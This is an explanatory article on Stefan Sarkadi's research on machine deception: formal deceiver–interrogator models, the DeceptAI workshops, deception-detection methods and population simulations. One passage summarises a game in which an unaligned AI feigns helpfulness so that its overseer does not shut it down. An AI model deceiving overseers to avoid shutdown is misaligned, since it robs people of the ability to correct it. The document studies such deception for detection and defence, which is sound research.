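# Stefan Sarkadi's research on machine deception and the DeceptAI workshops

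## Sarkadi's research programme and the two workshops on deceptive AI

Stefan Sarkadi is a computer scientist who studies how artificial agents could deceive people and each other, how deception spreads once many agents practise it, and how others might detect or deter it. Sarkadi began this work during a doctorate at King's College London and continues it at the University of Lincoln. Much of it uses formal models and computer simulations, alongside surveys of what people think about machines that lie. Sarkadi designs the agents in these models and simulations, and so knows exactly what beliefs and goals they have. Nobody has that kind of access to a commercial chatbot, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to the systems people use.

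Sarkadi and colleagues also organised the first two International Workshops on Deceptive AI, in 2020 and 2021. The workshops brought together researchers from a scattered field and produced a volume of proceedings.

### From philosophy of mind to defence

Sarkadi came to computing through philosophy, partly by accident. In a profile for I'm a Scientist, he recalled that the queue to enrol in psychology was too long. King's College London's page *Stefan Sarkadi* lists a 2014 bachelor's thesis on qualia (the felt qualities of experience) at the West University of Timisoara in Romania. His 2015 master's thesis at Edinburgh was subtitled "What is it like to be a robot?" According to the same profile, he visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for three months from 20 July 2018, during his doctorate.

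Sarkadi's research group, HIDE Lab, lists the doctoral thesis, *Deception*, under 2021. Sarkadi then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Inria, the French national computer science institute, and by October 2023 was back at King's as a postdoctoral researcher. Sarkadi went on to hold a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship on intelligence analysis and a lectureship at King's. According to HIDE Lab's *Core Team*, Sarkadi is now Associate Professor in AI for Defence and Security at Lincoln and still holds an Academy fellowship.

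REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms, calls Sarkadi's thesis "the first full computational treatment of deception" in AI in its biography *Stefan Sarkadi* (2023). That claim depends on the word "full", because logicians had been formalising parts of the subject for years, and Sarkadi cited many of them from the start.

The group's full name is the Hybrid Intelligence and Deception Exploration Lab. "Hybrid" refers to what Sarkadi calls hybrid societies, in which humans and machines interact as agents. Peta Masters, the co-investigator, wrote a doctoral thesis on how an agent moving through a space can hide its destination. Two postdoctoral researchers work in Lincoln's Centre for Defence and Security AI, and the lab's collaborators include Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. In HIDE Lab's *Projects*, the group says its central difficulty is how to model deceptive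 agents to understand them better without adding to the risks they pose.

### The 2018 proposal

*Deception*, Sarkadi's two-page doctoral proposal for the 2018 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), laid out the method that most of the later work follows. The method is to build agents that deceive, let them interact with agents that try to detect deception, and observe what emerges. Sarkadi planned to draw the scenarios from historical cases and intelligence analysis.

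Sarkadi gave three reasons for doing this. First, a theory of communication is incomplete without deception. Second, machines might develop their own reasons to deceive, and people who understand that reasoning can better prevent the deception. Third, deception looks like a necessary step towards AI that emulates human thought, so the programme was from the beginning partly about building deceptive machines as well as preventing them.

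The proposal relies on several ideas from computer science and psychology. A multi-agent system is a set of software agents, sometimes with humans among them, that act and communicate in a shared environment. Bidding programs in an online auction are one example. Sarkadi uses BDI agents, named for their beliefs, desires and intentions. The programmer specifies an agent's initial beliefs and its desires, which are the outcomes it would like to bring about. As the agent runs, it updates its beliefs from what it perceives, selects a goal it believes is achievable, and commits to a plan, which becomes its intention. Anyone who can inspect the program can see what goal the agent was pursuing when it acted.

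Theory of mind is the ability to represent what someone else believes, wants and intends. "She believes the money is in the drawer" is first-order reasoning about another mind, "she believes that I believe the money is in the drawer" is second-order, and each higher order adds another level.

Interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996, treats deception as an exchange between two people who watch and adjust to each other. Whether it succeeds depends on how far the target trusts the deceiver, how skilled each of them is at communicating, and how much mental effort the exchange requires of them. Sarkadi took the two roles from this literature and called them the Deceiver and the Interrogator. The Interrogator has to work out whether the Deceiver is deceiving. Sarkadi noted that an Interrogator is often unaware that deception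 is possible, which is worse than suspecting it and being unsure.

Sarkadi used an example about tea to explain why one would build minds into the agents instead of just collecting data on behaviour. Someone who hates tea but wants a friend to think otherwise drinks it in front of the friend every day. The friend reasonably concludes that the person likes tea, and only access to the person's intention would correct the mistake. Sarkadi inferred that studying inputs and outputs alone will most likely reveal nothing about hidden goals.

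I think the story supports a weaker claim. The friend could gather other evidence, such as what you order when you think you are alone. And the researcher who wrote a BDI model knows the hidden intention, but the friend still doesn't. The method is well suited to studying what deception is and when it would work, but catching a deceiver whose program nobody can read is a different problem.

The one worked example in the proposal adapts a scheme from Steven McCornack and colleagues' theory of information manipulation. It runs as follows:

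1. The Deceiver wants the Interrogator to believe *q*.
2. The Deceiver knows that *p* is false, and also knows that the Interrogator accepts "if *p*, then *q*".
3. The Deceiver says *p*.
4. The Interrogator puts *p* together with the rule and concludes *q*.

Let *p* be "the bridge is down" and *q* be "we must take the mountain road". The Deceiver never mentions the mountain road; the target infers that they must take it. Step 2 requires theory of mind, because the deception only works if the Deceiver knows which rule the target will apply. However, the sketch doesn't guarantee that *q* is false, because *q* can be true even when *p* is false and the rule is true (snow may have closed every other route). The only belief the Deceiver is certain to think false is *p*, which it planted by lying.

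### Deception, lies and bullshit

Sarkadi defines deception as one or more intended actions by which a Deceiver, in pursuit of some further goal, tries to make an Interrogator believe something that the Deceiver believes to be false.

- **Lie:** the seller knows the gearbox is failing and tells the buyer it is sound.
- **Bullshit:** the seller has never looked at the gearbox and calls it sound because buyers like to hear that. Whether it is true does not matter to the seller.
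- **Deception by telling the truth:** the seller wants to steer the buyer towards a dearer car, and knows that this buyer takes all sellers for liars. The seller says, truthfully, that the cheap car's gearbox is sound. The buyer concludes that it is broken.

The last case follows Sarkadi's own example, in which an Interrogator who thinks the Deceiver is a liar believes the opposite of whatever the Deceiver says. This is why Sarkadi distinguishes lying from deception. On this view, only deception requires theory of mind. A speaker can say something false without knowing anything about the listener, but to deceive the buyer, the seller has to know what the buyer thinks of sellers.

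The proposal's definition of a lie is rougher than its definition of deception. Sarkadi described lying as saying that something is true when in fact it is false, which read literally would turn every honest mistake into a lie. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, had already given a more careful version, in a logic with separate operators for belief, intention and communication. Write C(a,b,σ) for "a communicates σ to b" and B(a,σ) for "a believes σ". Sincere communication is then

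C(a,b,σ) ∧ B(a,σ)

and a lie replaces the second part with B(a,¬σ): the speaker believes the statement false. The commonest definition of lying among philosophers adds that the speaker intends the hearer to believe σ. Whether σ really is false plays no part, so someone who says what they wrongly think is untrue has still lied. Sakama and colleagues treat bullshit, withholding information and half-truths as further categories of dishonesty, each with its own definition.

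Researchers disagree about how much deception depends on theory of mind and intent. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* argues that an artificial agent can deceive without either. If that is right, Sarkadi's definition covers deliberate, calculated deception but leaves out systems that have merely learned that misleading behaviour works. If Sarkadi is right, one cannot call a machine deceptive without showing that it represents its target's beliefs, which is hard to do for a system that was not written in BDI form.

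### The workshops of 2020 and 2021

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a symposium on deceptive and counter-deceptive machines in 2015, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had a workshop on deceptive machines in 2017. In January 2020, *Call for Papers 1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI at ECAI20* (Sarkadi, 2020) announced another workshop for 8 and 9 June in Santiago de Compostela, alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The call began, "There is no dominant theory of deception."

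It then listed questions under five headings. What machine behaviour should count as deceptive, and how should researchers study it in machines as opposed to humans? What kinds of reasoning underlie it? How do cognition and deception affect each other? How does machines' ability to deceive affect society, and what would limit the damage? Lastly, how should engineers build agents so that people can know when and why the agents deceive, and should anyone build such agents at all?

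By March the organisers had moved the event, which they called DeceptECAI, to late August, and it took place entirely online on 30 August 2020. Sarkadi organised it with Peter McBurney of King's, Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and MIT. DeceptECAI's *Organisers* (2020) lists a programme committee of thirty. Most were academics, including the logicians Chiaki Sakama and Hans van Ditmarsch and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, but two came from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and one from MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government.

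On the workshop's home page, *1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI @ECAI2020* (DeceptECAI, 2020), the organisers distinguished between tools and agents. They described deepfakes, troll-bots and GPT-3, a language model then a few months old, as tools that people were using, for now, to deceive. Later machines might deceive without human involvement, and the organisers expected the distinction to become less clear, making it harder to tell who had produced fake news and to hold anyone responsible. They therefore asked the panel how we can hold deceptive machines accountable. The panel members were Alistair Isaac, a philosopher at Edinburgh whose work Sarkadi had cited for the claim that deception needs theory of mind, and Heather Roff of Johns Hopkins and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

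Van Ditmarsch gave the invited talk, "Lies, deception, and computation". The abstract for Umeå University's talk of the same name suggests that the subject was how much harder a computational task becomes when an agent must lie or allow for the possibility that others are lying. Van Ditmarsch knew of no hard results, only interesting open questions.

The second workshop, DeceptAI, was held with IJCAI on 19 August 2021, again online. Masters, then at Melbourne, organised it with Sarkadi, who was by then at Inria, and Ben Wright of the US Naval Research Laboratory. DeceptAI (2021) kept the previous year's questions almost word for word, added ethics to the heading on society, and widened the topics to include human–robot interaction and cybersecurity. There was more discussion than at the first workshop. One panel asked whether designers could agree on a best practice for making and deploying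 deceptive agents. Carlo Kopp of Monash University, an early researcher on information warfare, gave a talk on the science of deception.

*Deceptive AI* (Sarkadi, Wright and colleagues, 2021) is the joint proceedings of the two workshops, published by Springer. Its 179 pages contain 12 of the 16 papers submitted. Sixteen submissions is a small number for two international workshops, and the selection was not strict. The book's four parts cover conceptual frameworks and agent-based, logic-based and machine-learning approaches, which shows how little common method there was.

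A survey by Masters, Wally Smith, Sonenberg and Michael Kirley opens the volume. It aims to characterise deception across AI research that had mostly treated it piecemeal, a goal set out in the calls for papers.

Smith, a psychologist and amateur magician, also led a paper on stage magic. It argues that research has focused too much on the deceiver's mind and too little on the setting. A conjuror arranges the table, props and sightlines to invite a false conclusion, and an artificial agent could likewise exploit its environment. Smith's group was designing MindTrails, a game in which a software agent plays against a human, to make such principles precise enough to program. The work was still in progress, so the paper offers a perspective on the problem but no measurements. It is still a useful corrective to Sarkadi's proposal, which says little about the environment.

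Sakama's paper takes a logical approach and defines deception by its effect, as an act by which one person causes another to hold a false belief. It distinguishes four ways of doing this: lying, bluffing, telling the truth and leaving something out. Intent can be added as a condition but is not required. Sakama also allows for indirect deception, where false information passes from person to person. In practice, this definition gives very different results from Sarkadi's. If a chatbot repeats a falsehood from its training data and the user believes it, Sakama's definition would seem to count that as deception. Sarkadi's does not, because it requires a deceiver who intends the user to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. A failed attempt to deceive counts as deception under Sarkadi's definition but not under Sakama's.

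### After 2021

There seems to have been no third workshop. REPHRAIN wrote in 2023 of the "first two iterations", suggesting more might follow, but the lab's list of events on deceptive AI stops at 2021. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes a later meeting, unconnected with the DeceptAI series, on how to detect and prevent deception by AI systems. It was held in San Francisco on 13 February 2026 and attended by about 25 researchers, several of them from leading AI companies and government safety institutes.

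Sarkadi has moved to organising workshops on theory of mind. The lab co-organised the Theory of Mind for AI (ToM4AI) workshop at the AAAI conference in Philadelphia in early 2025. According to ToM4AI, the keynote speakers included the MIT cognitive scientists Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, and Harmen de Weerd of Groningen. A second edition took place in Singapore on 26 January 2026. According to ToM4AI's *Workshop Summary* (2026), Maarten Sap spoke there about what current language models miss when they infer what individuals mean, how people relate to each other and what a culture takes for granted.

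In *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume that Sarkadi co-edited, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) present theory of mind as something AI systems need to interpret people and respond to them well. Deception is one of several topics in the volume, which includes "Inside Deception: How to Exploit a Target" by Masters, Sarkadi, Tom Wallis and McBurney. The topic fits the workshop because theory of mind, the skill it aims to give machines, is a precondition for deceiving under Sarkadi's definition.

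## Formal models of one deceiver and one target

The 2018 proposal only sketched how a Deceiver might plan around an Interrogator's inferences. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues developed the sketch into a full model in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019). The model specifies what the Deceiver, Donald, and the Interrogator, Ivan, each believe, how Donald chooses what to say and how Ivan reacts. It covers a single exchange, in which Ivan asks whether something is true and Donald answers yes or no.

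### Donald and Ivan

As in the 2018 sketch, Donald thinks *p* is false and wants Ivan, who accepts the rule "if *p*, then *q*", to believe *q*. This time Donald also thinks *q* is false, and Ivan does not know whether *p* is true. Three preconditions must hold before the exchange can count as deceptive:

1. Ivan knows that it lacks some information, which is why it asks. Sarkadi and colleagues call this a weak condition, since Donald could also volunteer something Ivan never thought to ask about.
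2. Ivan is not yet aware of the conclusion Donald has in mind. An Ivan with a view about *q* would have to weigh the old belief against the new one, and the model has no procedure for that.
3. Donald has a theory of Ivan's mind. Without one, Donald might still say something that happens to mislead Ivan, but such an accident "cannot be called deception".

Sarkadi and colleagues based how Donald plans its answer on two processes from information manipulation theory 2, an account of how people deceive that Steven McCornack and colleagues published in 2014. Both processes also occur in honest conversation. In *pars pro toto* ("the part for the whole"), a speaker selects just enough information to convey a larger meaning. In *totum ex parte* ("the whole from the part"), the hearer works out the larger meaning from what the speaker said and from the context. Donald supplies a false part and lets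 Ivan infer the whole from it.

The exchange then runs as follows:

1. Donald imagines answering "*p*" and adds *p* to its list of Ivan's beliefs.
2. Donald checks whether *q* follows from the list. It does, because the list includes Ivan's rule.
3. Donald tries out "not *p*" in the same way. This time *q* does not follow.
4. Donald estimates the chance that "*p*" will work. If the estimate reaches Donald's threshold, it says "*p*". Otherwise it gives the other answer, which here is the truth.
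5. Ivan compares its trust in Donald with a threshold of its own. If trust is high enough, Ivan believes the answer. If not, Ivan believes the opposite. It then draws whatever conclusion follows.

Ivan never simulates Donald in return, so it cannot ask what Donald might stand to gain. Sarkadi and colleagues left that for later work.

The estimate in step 4 combines three numbers between 0 and 1. Two of them come from interpersonal deception theory: α is Ivan's trust in Donald, and β is Donald's communicative skill, which here means skill at reading that trust. The third, γ, is Donald's confidence in its picture of Ivan's mind. The estimated chance of success, θ, is their product:

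P(θ) = P(α) · P(β) · P(γ)

A cautious Donald lies only if the estimate is at least 0.75, while a reckless one needs an estimate of only 0.25. A sceptical Ivan believes an answer only if its trust is at least 0.75, while 0.25 is enough for a credulous one.

Because the model multiplies Ivan's actual trust by factors that cannot exceed 1, Donald's estimate of that trust can never be too high. A clumsy Donald therefore always underrates its chances, although one would expect many bad liars to overrate theirs. The multiplication also means that a lie can fail only when a reckless Donald meets a sceptical Ivan whose trust is below 0.75.

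### Two worked cases

In the first case trust is 0.4, and skill and confidence are both 0.8. Donald's estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. This Donald is cautious, so it gives up on the lie and truthfully says "not *p*". But Ivan is sceptical, and 0.4 is well below its threshold, so it decides that *p* must be true and concludes *q*, the false belief that Donald wanted it to have.

In the second case, Donald is a car dealer who believes a BMW is unsafe, and Ivan is a buyer who thinks it should buy a car if the car is safe. All three numbers are 0.8, so the estimate is about 0.51. That is enough for a reckless Donald, who says the car is safe. Ivan is sceptical, but its trust of 0.8 meets the threshold, so it believes Donald and concludes that it should buy the car.

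Sarkadi and colleagues set these values by hand and offer no model for computing them. Small changes in the values can change the outcome. If trust in the car sale were 0.7, Donald's estimate would be 0.45 and it would still lie, but the lie would fail because Ivan would disbelieve it. A cautious Donald would not have lied even at 0.8, because three equal values must each reach about 0.91 before their product passes 0.75. The cases show how the rules interact, but not how often such a lie would work.

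Sarkadi and colleagues also wrote the model as a program in Jason, a language for building BDI agents. In 2018, Alison Panisson, Sarkadi and others had programmed an agent that could lie, bullshit and deceive, but it acted with complete certainty and did not simulate its target to find the best deceptive move. The 2019 program adds this simulation and two functions that determine whether Donald will risk a lie and whether Ivan will trust the answer, so the same dealer can lie to one buyer and be honest with another.

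### "Unintended deception"

Sarkadi and colleagues call the outcome of the first case "unintended deception" and treat it as their most significant result. They conclude that scepticism can backfire, because a sceptic may give deceivers what they want without the deceivers having to do anything.

The result depends heavily on step 5, where Ivan treats an answer it distrusts as false. If Ivan suspended judgement instead, it would still not know whether *p* was true and would never reach *q*. The Jason program can already represent an agent that believes neither *p* nor "not *p*", so this would have been easy to include. Believing the opposite makes sense with someone who nearly always lies, but a sceptical Ivan does it at any level of trust below 0.75. If trust of 0.7 means Ivan considers the answer 70% likely to be true, Ivan believes the less likely option.

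A credulous Ivan makes the same mistake once its trust falls below 0.25. Every pairing ends this way at that level of trust, because Donald's estimate is then also below 0.25 and even a reckless Donald tells the truth. Ivan is harmed because it believes the opposite of Donald's answer, and it would have been protected if it had only doubted the answer.

The name "unintended deception" is also a problem, because Sarkadi's definition requires the deceiver to intend the false belief, and the third precondition excludes outcomes that Donald did not reason its way towards. In the first case, Donald would like Ivan to believe *q* but picks the answer that it expects *not* to have that effect. It simulates Ivan as believing whatever he is told, so it cannot foresee the reversal. The paper separately defines *successful* deception, which only requires Ivan to reach a belief that Donald desires and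 thinks false. "Unintended deception" fits this second definition but not the first. It seems more accurate to call it Ivan's mistake, from which Donald happens to benefit.

If Donald expected the reversal and told the truth for that reason, he would be deceiving, like the seller in the 2018 proposal's example of deception by truth-telling. Sarkadi and colleagues note that this would require a higher order of theory of mind than their agents have.

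### Defining deception by behaviour

Whether a trained AI system has beliefs or intentions is contentious. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) avoids the problem by defining an *incentive* to deceive without mentioning either.

Ward and colleagues' main example is a game between an AI and a human overseer. The AI is equally likely to be aligned with the human's preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. The AI gains or loses 1 point depending on whether helping suits its type, and 10 points depending on whether it stays on. An unaligned AI would rather not help, but helps anyway to stay on. In the equilibrium they analyse, both types help and the human never shuts the AI down.

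The test for deception is to imagine that the human can see the AI's type directly. The human would then shut down the unaligned AI, whatever it did. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive, because knowing its type would change the human's decision, and the AI can influence that decision only while its type is hidden.

This definition is broad. In another example, an AI earns its reward by accurately predicting where a diamond is, and it reports the location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, so the human cannot tell whether the diamond is still in the vault. The AI gains nothing from the human's confusion, but under the definition it still has an incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues considered this breadth useful for safety guarantees but a weakness for describing what an agent is doing.

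Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, brought belief and intention back, but defined them through behaviour:

- **Belief:** an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knows the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.
- **Intention:** an agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been achieved.
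- **Deception:** S deceives T about a statement if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the statement although it is false, and S does not believe it.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a weak army deceives if it always defends its position so that the enemy will think it is strong. A submarine crew that honestly reports the location of a minefield does not deceive, even if noise garbles the message and another crew forms a false belief. Donald's honest answer in the first worked case seems much like the submarine's message, with Ivan's distrust in place of the noise, so the definition would presumably exclude it too.

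The behavioural approach can in principle cover a trained system whose internal workings nobody can interpret, including one with no model of other minds. However, it needs a full description of the game, including everyone's payoffs and what each player would do if they knew more. Few real deployments have such a description, and Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. Sarkadi's approach gives a mechanism, including the inference that made Donald lie and the step at which a different Ivan would have avoided being deceived, but only for agents built in this way.

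### Detecting a deceiver that the victim cannot model

Ivan's weakness is that Donald can model it and it cannot model Donald. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, a paper that Sarkadi co-wrote, ask what an agent in this position can do. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard framework for planning under uncertainty about other agents and their beliefs.)

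The framework ranks agents by depth of mentalising, which is another name for order of theory of mind, though the numbering differs. An agent at level −1 has no model of its opponent. An agent at level 0 assumes its opponent is at level −1, an agent at level 1 assumes level 0, and so on. No agent can correctly model one above it, because that would require modelling an opponent who already has a complete model of the agent itself, which leads to a paradox of self-reference. The shallower agent's list of possible opponents therefore doesn't include the real one, and further evidence only shifts its confidence among the wrong candidates.

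Alon and colleagues show this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of two kinds of sender. One makes random offers, and the receiver should accept anything from it because refusing has no effect on later offers. The other tries to keep as much as it can but raises its offer after a refusal, so the receiver can gain by refusing low offers.

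A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a self-interested sender would almost never make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the low offers don't change the receiver's mind. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The receiver cannot work out what the sender is doing, but it can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues give it two checks:

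- **Typical behaviour:** the receiver simulates 200 sequences of play for each kind of sender it knows, and compresses them with the file-compression program gzip. A run of near-identical low offers compresses much better than random offers do, which gives the impostor away.
- **Expected reward:** the receiver compares its total earnings with the range it would expect from each kind of sender.

The receiver permanently rules out any sender type that fails either check. Once no types remain, it refuses every further offer, which leaves both players worse off. The sender can simulate the receiver, so it foresees this and has a reason to avoid it.

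With one setting of the two checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and pay more to maintain the deception.

The defence lowers the receiver's earnings even against a sender who really is random. Average earnings fell from 0.5 per round to about 0.4 with the checks at their loosest, and at strict settings false alarms were almost certain. A greedier deceiver, one that tried to keep at least half of each unit, usually set off the checks early. The receiver then earned less than the 0.1 per round it would have got if it had been fooled, although the deceiver lost out too. No single setting of the checks was best against every sender.

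Alon and colleagues also tested a zero-sum game in which one player knows which of two payoff tables is in use and the other has to guess from the first player's moves. A level-1 player can bluff a level-0 opponent, but a level-2 opponent recognises the bluff and exploits it. When the level-1 player had the typical-behaviour check, it detected that its opponent was acting strangely and switched to the move with the best worst-case result, which left both players with zero.

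The receiver in these games has an accurate list of possible opponents that lacks only the deeper ones. Outside a simulation, an unexpected move could just as well mean that the list was wrong, and the checks cannot tell a deceiver from an honest opponent who is not on it. The paper also uses a broad notion of deception. Most people would call it bargaining when a receiver turns down low offers to push the price up, but the paper counts this as deceiving the sender.

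### Theory of mind in language models

Alon and colleagues suggest running a similar check on the output of language models, which might use theory of mind to manipulate people, but did not try it. Researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind. Much of the evidence comes from the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists devised for children. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

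Alon, Barnby and colleagues, including Sarkadi, wrote *All You Need is Sally-Anne* (2025) as an April Fools' joke. In it they announce a model that matches three-year-olds on this test and present the result as strong support for theory of mind in AI. In the serious conclusion, they argue that such tests cover only a narrow part of theory of mind, and that researchers designed them to study human development and may learn little by giving them to machines. A language model can pass by recognising a familiar pattern, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by reading its questioner's body language. The paper recommends using live social situations instead of fixed stories.

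Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, both since superseded, got perfect scores on a copy of the Sally-Anne story but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) adds that a model could match people's answers without computing them as people do. Someone misled by a machine may not care how it worked out what they believed, but under Sarkadi's definition, that determines whether the machine deceived them.

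The joke paper's conclusion also claims that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is poorly suited to learning nested beliefs. It reports no experiment testing this, and later results give some reason to doubt it.

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained a language model to catch deceivers in Avalon, a party game in which two secretly "Evil" players try to sabotage three "Good" ones. They draw directly on Sarkadi's work, citing the 2018 proposal on the need to describe how deception is structured and his later simulations of an arms race in theory of mind. Like the 2019 model, theirs combines information manipulation theory 2 and interpersonal deception theory with theory of mind. They note that the 2019 paper provided no training data, and they supply 5,000 utterances from 250 games.

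Most of the utterances are labelled with one of 37 tactics, such as half-truths or reverse accusations. Each round also includes an investigator's written reasoning about what every other player believes and, for the strongest suspects, what they want the investigator to believe and why. By the end of the game, this reasoning correctly identifies both Evil players in 93% of games, compared with 17% for guessing. The 93% is probably inflated, because language models wrote two versions of the reasoning for each round, and the model that chose between them knew the true roles and favoured the version closer to them when both were equally good.

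Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on 25 new games. The best version identified exactly the two Evil players in 18 games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol was two games behind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 12 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14. The differences among the top scores mean little because there were so few games and the best version was trained only once, but it is notable that such a small model performed comparably.

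Language models wrote almost all the dialogue in these games, and the deceivers followed assigned roles and tactics. On 20 games between human players, the trained model was better at spotting suspects round by round, mainly because it missed fewer guilty players. In its final verdicts, however, it named exactly the right pair in only 7 games, compared with 4 for the untrained model given the same instructions and 8 for the untrained model given different ones.

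## Simulations of deception in populations of agents

The 2019 model ends after one question and one answer, so it cannot show whether lying remains advantageous once others copy the successful liars, or how much policing it takes to restrain them. To study this, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, simulated a hundred agents instead of two and left out nearly all the psychology. Each agent has a strategy, such as "cooperator" or "deceiver", but holds no beliefs about others and never speaks. A set of formulas calculates agents' payoffs from the mix of strategies in the population.

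### Shared knowledge as a public good

Sarkadi and colleagues treated a society's shared knowledge as a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to produce it. They modelled it with a public goods game. Each player may contribute 1 unit to a pool, which is tripled and divided equally among all players. If four out of five players contribute, everyone receives 2.4 units, so each contributor gains 1.4 and the free-rider gains 2.4. All five would do well if everyone contributed, but each does better by not contributing.

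Paying into the pool stands for sharing true information. A defector openly contributes nothing. A deceiver contributes something false and passes for a cooperator, so the agents who punish defectors leave it alone. Loners stay out of the game for a small fixed income of 0.3. The remaining strategies are kinds of police, who also pay their own contribution:

- **Peer punishers** fine defectors after the game and bear a cost for each one.
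- **Pool punishers** pay a fixed amount in advance towards fining defectors, even if there turn out to be none.
- **Interrogators** question agents who appear to cooperate, and fine the deceivers they catch.

Ordinary cooperators pay a small tax to support the police. Every agent starts as a defector. Five agents at a time play the game, and agents tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. Occasionally an agent switches strategy at random. Sarkadi and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times at each of two strengths of imitation, with 100,000 games per run.

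### What it costs to deceive

The deceiver's cost has two parts, both of which come from interpersonal deception theory. Keeping up a false front takes mental effort, and the effort lets evidence slip out:

load = agents to convince × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

leakage = interrogators × (1 − skill) × fine

Skill ranges from 0 to 1, and the fine is 0.8. Trust is the share of the population that is not openly defecting. This definition is based on communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that lies usually work because people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. When many agents openly defect, everyone is warier and deceivers have to work harder.

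Suppose a deceiver has a skill of 0.5 in a population of 10 defectors, 10 loners and 80 others, 5 of whom are interrogators. Trust is 0.9. The load is 80 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4, and the leakage is 5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2. An agent meets only 4 of the other 99 in each game, so the model multiplies the total of 6 by 4/99, which gives a loss of about 0.24. The deceiver saves a contribution of 1, so its net gain is about 0.76. About 52 of the 80 would have to be interrogators before the deceiver lost more than it saved.

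Interrogators lose much more than deceivers. Suppose 20 of the 80 agents are deceivers and 55 are ordinary cooperators. An interrogator loses 0.5 for each of those 75 agents and, on average, another 0.25 per deceiver for punishing the ones it catches. The total is 42.5, or about 1.7 after scaling, and the interrogator gets back only about 0.2 as its share of the tax. An interrogator therefore loses roughly seven times as much as a deceiver.

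In the trust formula, oddly, only defectors lower trust, so deceivers never make anyone suspicious, however many there are. In a population of only deceivers, trust would be perfect and agents would lose nothing by deceiving. In truth-default theory, by contrast, people stop presuming honesty when they find evidence of deception.

### The six games

Sarkadi and colleagues compared six versions of the game. In the last two, one kind of agent, called an "enforcer" here, both interrogates and punishes. Enforcers punish defectors either as peers or through a pool. The table gives the percentage of cooperators, including police, followed by the percentage of free-riders. The rest are loners.

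| Game | Deceivers? | Police | Weaker imitation | Perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Peer and pool punishers | 99.8 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
| 2 | Yes | Peer and pool punishers | 19.3 / 61.8 | 19.5 / 61.8 |
| 3 | Yes | Pool punishers, interrogators | 18.7 / 59.2 | 18.7 / 59.4 |
| 4 | Yes | Peer punishers, interrogators | 20.2 / 60.1 | 20.3 / 59.9 |
| 5 | Yes | Pool enforcers | 13.9 / 60.1 | 13.4 / 60.2 |
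| 6 | Yes | Peer enforcers | 27.8 / 49.3 | 77.0 / 15.9 |

Without deceivers, peer punishers take over almost completely. Adding deceivers prevents this, and open defectors then become more common than the deceivers themselves, at 32% of the population compared with 29% in game 2. Presumably deceivers get higher payoffs than peer punishers and displace them, after which open defection becomes advantageous again. Separate interrogators barely help, since they never exceed about 5% of the population.

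Peer enforcers do better because their costs shrink once nearly everyone is an enforcer and there is hardly anyone left to question or fine, whereas pool enforcers have to pay their fixed 0.7 even when everybody is honest. A lone deceiver among 99 peer enforcers would face leakage of 99 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 39.6, or 1.6 after scaling, which is more than the contribution it saves.

### Does this support decentralised policing?

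Sarkadi and colleagues concluded that societies should avoid centralised regulation of public knowledge and let members investigate and sanction each other. Their examples included the Silk Road, an online drug market whose forums let buyers check a seller's record, and WT.Social, a social network by Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, where users take down bad material themselves.

The evidence for this is one game at one strength of imitation, perfect imitation. At the other setting, "weak/intermediate", free-riders still outnumber cooperators by 49% to 28%. In the standard rule, an agent copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*sd*)), where *d* is the difference in their earnings and *s* is the strength of imitation. The "weak/intermediate" setting is *s* = 1,000. If the simulation uses the standard rule, an agent at that setting copies someone who earns just 0.01 more with a probability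 above 99.99%. So the cooperative result seems to disappear when imitation is very slightly less than perfect.

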